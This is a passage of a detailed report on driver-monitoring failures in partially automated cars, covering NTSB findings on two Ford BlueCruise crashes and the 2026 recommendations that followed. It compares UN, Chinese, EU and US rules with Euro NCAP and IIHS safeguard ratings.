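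The San Antonio failure looks much like Williston's. In both, the measurements were good enough to show a problem, but the software reset its record of earlier lapses after a token response. Engineers can correct that by having the software add up lapses over time. This might still have done little in San Antonio, because the driver had already failed to heed a well-timed warning.

The failure in the Philadelphia crash is harder to fix. Software that adds up glances away from the road would have counted none, because the driver's gaze never left the windshield. Detecting the phone would take a camera with a wider view, or software that checks for other signs, such as eyes focused at a short distance or a gaze that stays fixed when it should be scanning the road. Even then, an impaired driver without a phone might stare straight ahead and see very little.

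### The 2026 recommendations and Ford's position

The NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations in letters dated 14 April. It asked the US Department of Transportation for comprehensive guidelines on partial automation, covering how the safety systems work together, how fast the automation may go, and how its design can keep drivers engaged.

It asked NHTSA for three new rules:

- Cars with partial automation should notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that it has to report.
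- Their crash recorders should store whether the automation was available and on, which alerts the driver received, and any system faults.
- They should have driver monitoring that adds up short glances away, distinguishes a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, and gives alerts through several senses early enough to limit the time with eyes off the road.

The NTSB asked Ford to build the same three monitoring abilities into its new vehicles. It also wants BlueCruise to work only with automatic emergency braking switched on, and with speed control that caps how far a driver can exceed the speed limit. The Mach-E's optional version allows up to 20 mph over the limit, so with it on, the Philadelphia car could still have approached the work zone crash at 65 mph.

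The six recommendations do not include having carmakers check for hands on the wheel in hands-free mode. This fits the evidence from the two crashes, in which the drivers' main failure was not noticing a stopped car. The recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so they would not change cars already on the road.

The letter asked Ford to reply within 90 days, by mid-July 2026. Ford had told investigators that it would not expect any current system combining radar and a camera to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at such speeds, and that it considers its caution about false braking consistent with the rest of the industry. Ford also said that a driver who has been looking far from the road, such as at the floor, must look back at it for longer to reset the gaze timer, but that this is unusual. This requirement did not apply in San Antonio.

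Ford's point about braking is reasonable, and the NTSB agreed that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance could do. But that limitation makes driver monitoring more important, because a carmaker that knows its car will probably not brake for a stopped vehicle at 70 mph is relying on the driver to prevent the crash.

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

The failed checks in these six crashes do not show that the checks usually fail, because investigators see only the drives that ended in a crash. NTSB reports do not include drivers who avoided a crash by looking up after a warning and braking.

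Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check catches 95% of dangerous lapses. In 1,000 lapses that coincide with a hazard, it catches 950 and misses 50. If half of the missed lapses and 1% of the caught ones end in a crash, 25 crashes follow a miss and 9 or 10 follow a warning. About 72% of the crashes would then involve a failed check, even though the check worked 95% of the time. The real numbers are unknown, but a collection of crashes would make almost any system look bad.

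Counting more crashes would not solve this, and the American count is incomplete. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The rule covers crashes with a death, a hospital visit, a deployed airbag, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterward, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterward, when the NTSB called.

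By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its cases from data its cars sent to the company, whereas Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The gap between the two companies therefore partly reflects differences in how they learn of crashes, and the figures cannot be used to rank their systems by safety. The figures also leave out the miles driven with the automation on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

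Records of known crashes can also have gaps. In San Antonio, the module that runs BlueCruise saved nothing about the crash, and one of Ford's two data programmes had stopped recording five and a half minutes earlier. In Philadelphia, the same module kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. Investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool to read the data, and without them the police could not have known that hands-free mode was on. NHTSA had planned to propose that crash recorders store more about partial automation, but dropped the plan in 2025.

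The NTSB's proposed minimum for recorded data includes the alerts a driver received, but alerts alone do not show whether the car detected the driver's hands correctly. Counting missed releases and false warnings requires comparing the sensor's output with where the hands actually were, as the Autopilot study did with video. Neither Ford stored a continuous record of its driver's hands, and the best evidence of hand position from either crash is a single photograph.

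## What regulations and safety ratings require

The NTSB can only recommend better driver monitoring, while regulators decide what carmakers have to build. In Europe, Japan and many other markets, a carmaker must get each type of car approved before sale, under regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA intervenes later if one proves unsafe. China, which like the US is outside the UN approval agreement, writes its own mandatory standards. Safety raters such as Euro NCAP and IIHS have no legal power, but a bad public score can reduce a carmaker's sales.

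### UN Regulation 79

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including ordinary lane centring. It requires the car to detect whether the driver is holding the wheel while lane centring is steering at more than 10 km/h. Carmakers can choose which sensor to use.

If the driver lets go of the wheel, a picture of hands on a steering wheel must appear within 15 seconds. Within 30 seconds of letting go, the hands or the wheel in the picture must turn red and a warning sound must start. If the driver still does not take hold, lane centring must switch off within 30 seconds of the sound starting. An emergency sound, different from the first, must then play for at least five seconds unless the driver takes the wheel sooner.

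A driver can let go of the wheel for a minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, before the car has to stop steering. If the driver has collapsed, switching off the steering also leaves nobody steering the car. IIHS criticised Volvo's older Pilot Assist for this.

### How Regulation 171 defines a disengaged driver

*UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024), in force since 22 September 2024, covers partial automation that goes beyond what Regulation 79 allows. Carmakers can still get basic lane centring approved under Regulation 79 alone, so new cars may follow either set of rules.

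The regulation counts a driver as disengaged when the system judges that, at that moment, the driver cannot safely take in the situation, plan, decide or step in. No sensor on sale can determine that, and the regulation's introduction concedes that monitoring cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement. The working rules replace the definition with two things a car can measure:

- A driver is *motorically* disengaged after removing their hands from the steering wheel.
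- A driver is *visually* disengaged when their gaze or head points away from every area that matters for driving at that moment.

The regulation requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. The car must at least track eye gaze, and it may use head position when it cannot determine gaze or when head position gives the answer sooner. The carmaker decides which areas matter for driving and must justify them to the approval authority, but it must not include the dashboard or instrument panel. The regulation does not specify a sensor for monitoring hands.

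Under this definition, a driver resting two fingers on the rim is engaged because their hands are still on the wheel. JTEKT's engineers would disagree because they want to detect whether the driver is steering.

### Warning times under the two regulations

The table gives the deadline for each step, in seconds after the driver lets go or looks away. The bracketed figures apply when the car can confirm that the driver is not visually disengaged, which lets it delay the first hands-on request by up to five seconds.

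| Step | Regulation 79, hands off | Regulation 171, hands off | Regulation 171, eyes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 | 5 (10) | 5 |
| Stronger warning | 30 | 15 (20) | 8 |
| Order to take over the driving | Not required | Not required | 13 |
| Last step | 60, lane centring switches off | 25 (30), car starts a safe stop | 18, car starts a safe stop |

The times in Regulation 171 apply above 10 km/h. The first hands-on request may be silent, but the stronger one must add a sound or a vibration. Because a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a visual signal, the first eyes-on request must include a second signal unless the car can confirm that the driver saw the visual one. Carmakers may start further along the warning sequence, skip steps, or hold back one warning while another is active.

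As its last step, Regulation 171 requires the car to stop itself, which is safer for a driver who has collapsed. If the car can change lanes when the driver confirms, it must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a highway where that is possible and safe.

The shorter hands-off limit is hard to meet with torque sensing alone. In the earlier example, an attentive driver with a light grip got a false warning every few minutes with a 15-second timer. With a 5-second timer, the same driver would get one every 10 seconds, and few drivers would tolerate that. If a camera confirms that the driver's eyes are on the road, the timer can run for 10 seconds, but false warnings would still come every 45 seconds. Regulation 171 does not prescribe a sensing method, but its time limits strongly favour a capacitive rim or a camera that can see the hands.

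These times all limit how late a warning may be, but not how often the car may warn a driver whose hands are on the wheel. A carmaker could comply with a sensor that misses half of all relaxed grips and so gives drivers false warnings. Those drivers may then learn, as the Autopilot volunteers seem to have, that nudging the wheel works better than resting a hand on it.

### Short glances, brief touches and lockout

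To end a hands-on request, a driver must put at least one hand on the wheel, but the warning rules do not specify how long it must stay there. If a one-second touch resets a five-second timer, a driver could avoid every request by touching the wheel for one second in every six, or about 17% of the time, up from 6% with a 15-second timer.

UNECE rules count a look back at the road only if it lasts long enough for the situation, and at least 0.2 seconds. A look of 0.2 seconds was also enough to reset Ford's timer before the San Antonio crash. Regulation 171 also requires carmakers to have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as demanding a longer look at the road or warning the driver at once. Ford's system lacked this safeguard. The regulation sets no number for it, so its strength depends on what the carmaker proposes and the approval authority accepts.

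The regulation requires the system to disable itself until the next time the car starts if the driver shows prolonged lack of engagement, at least when this has led to more than one safe-stop response. It would therefore allow a driver to ignore every warning, let the car begin to stop, take back control, and switch the system back on once. IIHS wants a lockout after the first safe-stop response.

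Regulation 171 also permits but does not require cooperative steering. The system may stay active while the driver makes minor corrections, for example to steer around a pothole. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, which is a torque of 9.5 N·m on a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 m.

Carmakers must guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse and unauthorised changes to the system. Companies have sold weights for steering wheels since at least 2018, so an approval authority could fairly ask how a car deals with one. But the warning rules do not require a car to tell a hand from an object.

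### Hands-free driving and the 2026 amendments

The original Regulation 171 left its paragraphs on hands-free driving empty, marked only as reserved. The 01 series of amendments filled them in. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the series was written to allow cars to skip hands-on requests and to start manoeuvres such as lane changes themselves. It became binding on 26 September 2025, six months after the UN notified member countries (United Nations, 2025), because none of them objected.

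The permission for hands-free driving applies to highways, which the regulation defines as roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The eyes-on check still applies there, so a driver in hands-free mode has to meet only the requirements in the right-hand column of the table above.

Carmakers want to extend the permission. A proposed supplement to the 01 series would let cars withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A draft from OICA, the international carmakers' association, defines these as roads that may carry pedestrians and cyclists but have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a barrier between directions, and no intersections or marked crossings at road level. In May 2026, China's expert objected that the category did not fit Chinese road classes, and Norway's expert asked what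 the safety benefit would be. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, still sent the supplement on for a vote in November 2026.

A larger change, the 02 series, widens the use of manoeuvres that the car starts itself. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, the car may overtake without the driver's confirmation on all roads, including city streets, but the driver's hands must be on the wheel except on motorways. The series also tightens driver monitoring and warnings.

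The UN committee that votes on these regulations adopted the 02 series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). It should become binding around January 2027, after the same notification period as the 01 series. The UN's first rules for fully self-driving cars, adopted at the same session, take effect that month (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Older approvals will stay valid for longer, but a late amendment lets countries refuse some of them from 1 September 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026).

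### Norway's reservation

Norway had expressed a reservation in January, when GRVA approved the draft. Its delegate welcomed the better driver monitoring but warned that combining more hands-off driving with manoeuvres the car starts itself could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The session reports are in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

At the same meeting, China's delegate asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before the regulation was amended again. Norway's delegate asked something similar. The chair of the task force that drafted the text, a Russian delegate, replied that each phase of the work added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. GRVA's chair added that the regulation was expected to improve safety, and invited countries to submit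 data.

The task force chair's reply explains why the regulation keeps changing, but it does not provide the evidence the delegates asked for or address Norway's reservation. Some relevant evidence comes from fka's simulator and road studies, which found no systematic disadvantage for hands-free driving with a gaze check. But those studies compared hand positions, and Norway is worried about a driver who neither steers nor decides when to overtake. There is reason to share Norway's concern because, according to Regulation 171's introduction, drivers are more likely to trust a system and supervise it less the better it works.

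ETSC makes a related objection that looking towards the road does not guarantee that a driver is mentally ready. It also complains that no EU agency collects data on crashes involving these systems. Carmakers must report safety-critical events to approval authorities, but UNECE rules count a crash only if the system was on or on standby at the moment of collision. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes where the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so it includes cases where the system switched off just before.

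### China's mandatory standard

China approved GB 47955-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for partial automation, on 27 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles and sets separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, systems that can change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准发布* (孙, 2026) lists uneven product quality, unclear system limits and frequent crashes caused by driver misuse as the reasons for the standard.

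The industry ministry's summary, published in the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), describes China's standard as consistent with Regulation 171 at its core but more detailed on detecting the driver's state, informing users and the conditions in which a system may operate. China also adds track scenarios with explicit pass conditions, alongside road tests and document checks, and regulates instruction manuals and user training. Li reports that the standard should also help authorities trace what happened after an incident.

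The summary lists no warning times or lockout rule. The times reported in the press may come from the drafts of 2025 and April 2026, and are not a reliable guide to the final text. S&P Global reports that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving, so hands-on detection will probably matter more there than in Europe, where the UN rules now allow hands-free motorway driving.

### The EU distraction warning and the US gap

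The European Union also requires a distraction warning in cars without partial automation. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) has required it in new types of car since July 2024 and in every new car since July 2026.

The technical rules divide the driver's surroundings into areas, measured from a reference point 635 mm above a fixed point on the driver's seat. If the driver looks at the low part of the cabin, where a phone in the lap would be, the car must warn them after 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or after 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The annex published by the Council of the EU specifies that the system must work by day and by night. The driver can switch it off, but it turns back on the next time the car starts.

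A European driver who looks down at a phone on a motorway should get a warning after 3.5 seconds, sooner than Regulation 171 requires for partial automation. But the distraction warning covers fewer gaze directions, and its rules don't cover hands. A long look outside the low zone may not trigger it, and a phone held in line with the road, as in Philadelphia, would not.

No U.S. federal motor vehicle safety standard specifies a sensor, warning timing, escalation or lockout for partial automation, and the NTSB has asked for such a standard without success. A carmaker could legally sell a hands-free system with no driver monitoring, though it would risk a defect investigation and a recall like the one Tesla issued for Autopilot in 2023. This process is slow, as Tesla's recall came more than seven years after the 2016 Williston crash.

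In 2023, ISO published ISO/PAS 11585, a voluntary specification for hands-free partial automation. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Following ISO/PAS 11585 can help a carmaker show that its design meets accepted practice, but carmakers have to comply only if a law or contract refers to it.

### Euro NCAP's tests

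Euro NCAP reorganised its star rating in 2026. One of the rating's four stages, called Safe Driving, scores driver monitoring in every car, with or without partial automation. Cars earn points for tracking the driver's eyes and head continuously and for making their crash-avoidance systems more sensitive when the driver is distracted. They can also earn points for detecting impairment and for stopping safely when the driver no longer responds.

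Euro NCAP's distraction tests cover a single look away of about three to four seconds, as well as the rule on accumulated short looks, which would address the pattern in San Antonio. Carmakers supply a file of evidence, and Euro NCAP checks it with spot tests. The conditions it considers include sunglasses, face masks, hair over the eyes and poor light, which all cause problems for cameras.

Euro NCAP has also graded motorway assistance separately since 2020. A car's score for assistance counts only up to its score for keeping the driver engaged. In the first round, the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance and 36 for engagement, so only 36 of its assistance points counted. Adding 95 for its safety backup gave it 131 out of 200 and a grade of "Moderate". The engagement score covered the system's name and marketing as well as its driver monitoring, so the low score did not reflect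 the torque sensor alone.

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS rates the safeguards around partial automation, not how well the car drives. For a good rating, a system must ensure that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel or ready to take it. IIHS also assesses the alerts and their timing, what the car does when the driver fails to respond, whether the driver stays involved in lane changes and steering, and whether the system cannot be used when safety features such as seat belts or emergency braking are not in use.

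The institute's engineers also tried to fool the car by draping cheesecloth over the driver's head to hide the face from the camera and strapping ankle weights to the steering wheel to imitate hands. The weights are a sensible test of a torque sensor but probably a less severe test of a capacitive rim, because a cloth bag of sand or metal pellets has no good electrical path back to the car's body and should add much less capacitance than a palm. An orange or a water bottle might be harder for a capacitive sensor to distinguish from a hand.

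IIHS published its first ratings in March 2024, covering 14 systems, and rated none of them good. It rated Teammate in the Lexus LS acceptable, and Super Cruise in the GMC Sierra and ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link in the Nissan Ariya marginal. It rated the other 11 poor, including both of Ford's systems in the Mustang Mach-E and both of Tesla's. Consumer Reports, however, has ranked Ford's BlueCruise first among active driving assistance systems. The two organisations weigh different things, so a buyer who sees only one of the scores could misread it.

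### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Sensing method | Time to first warning | Hands-free driving | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79 | Must detect that the driver is holding the wheel; sensor left open | 15 seconds | Not allowed | None |
| UN Regulation 171 | Must monitor hands and gaze; hand sensor left open | 5 seconds for hands (10 if eyes are on the road), 5 for eyes | On highways, since the 01 series | Until the next start, at the latest after a second safe-stop response |
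| China, GB 47955-2026 | Must detect the driver's state, in more detail than Regulation 171 | Not in the ministry's summary | Prohibited, according to S&P Global | Not in the ministry's summary |
| EU distraction warning | Gaze | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h | Not covered | None |
| US federal standards | None required | None | Not prohibited | None |
| Euro NCAP, 2026 | Eye and head tracking | About 3 to 4 seconds for one long look, 10 in any 30 for short looks | Not covered by the distraction tests | Rewards a safe stop if the driver does not respond |
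| IIHS ratings | Must monitor gaze and hands | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds | Accepted if hands are ready | For the rest of the drive, after the car has had to intervene |

Carmakers must not exceed the legal times, but they need to meet the raters' times only to earn points, so a car can miss every figure in the last two rows and still be sold.

### What passing a test establishes

In Regulation 79's hands-off test, a driver switches on lane centring on a track with marked lanes, lets go of the wheel, and keeps driving until the system turns itself off. The track must be long enough for at least 65 seconds of hands-off driving. The driver then repeats the test near the system's top speed. GlobalAutoRegs describes a 2021 proposal to end the faster run at the first visual warning, since another test already checks the whole sequence.

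A pass shows that the timer works and that the sensor detects an empty wheel under those conditions. The test cannot show whether the system falsely warns drivers who hold the wheel lightly, or whether a knee, a weight or a bottle would stop the warnings.

Under Regulation 171, the approval authority also audits the carmaker's safety case, the system then goes through track and road tests, and the carmaker must keep monitoring it in service. But the rules on hands-on requests set no conditions for gloves, steering wheel covers, hand position or a wet rim, and the IIHS and Euro NCAP checks described above concern weights, hidden faces and eyes. Carmakers may well test with gloves and water in their own laboratories, but buyers have no public score that shows this.

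A wet steering wheel rim is a better candidate for a compulsory test than gloves. Drivers will complain to the dealer about false warnings caused by gloves, but they have no reason to complain when a wet rim keeps the system from detecting that they have let go. A car approved under Regulation 171 would still be checking the driver's gaze, which limits the danger, but one approved under Regulation 79 may have no other way to monitor the driver.

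Even a well-chosen test reveals little about rare errors if engineers run it only a few times. Suppose a car detects that the driver has let go in 10 runs out of 10. The true rate of missed releases could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, since a sensor that failed that often would pass all 10 runs about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 runs without a failure, and testing each road surface, glove and grip separately would multiply that number. This is a good reason for Regulation 171 to require data from cars in service. As the American crash reports show, though, the quality of such data depends on what each car transmits, and a car cannot report a release that its own sensor missed.

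Software updates can make a safety rating out of date. Regulation 171 ties an approval to an identification number for the relevant software, so an authority can tell which version it approved, but a rating is not tied to a software version. Tesla has changed both Autopilot's warnings and its monitoring since IIHS tested it, so a car sold today may be better or worse than its poor rating suggests.
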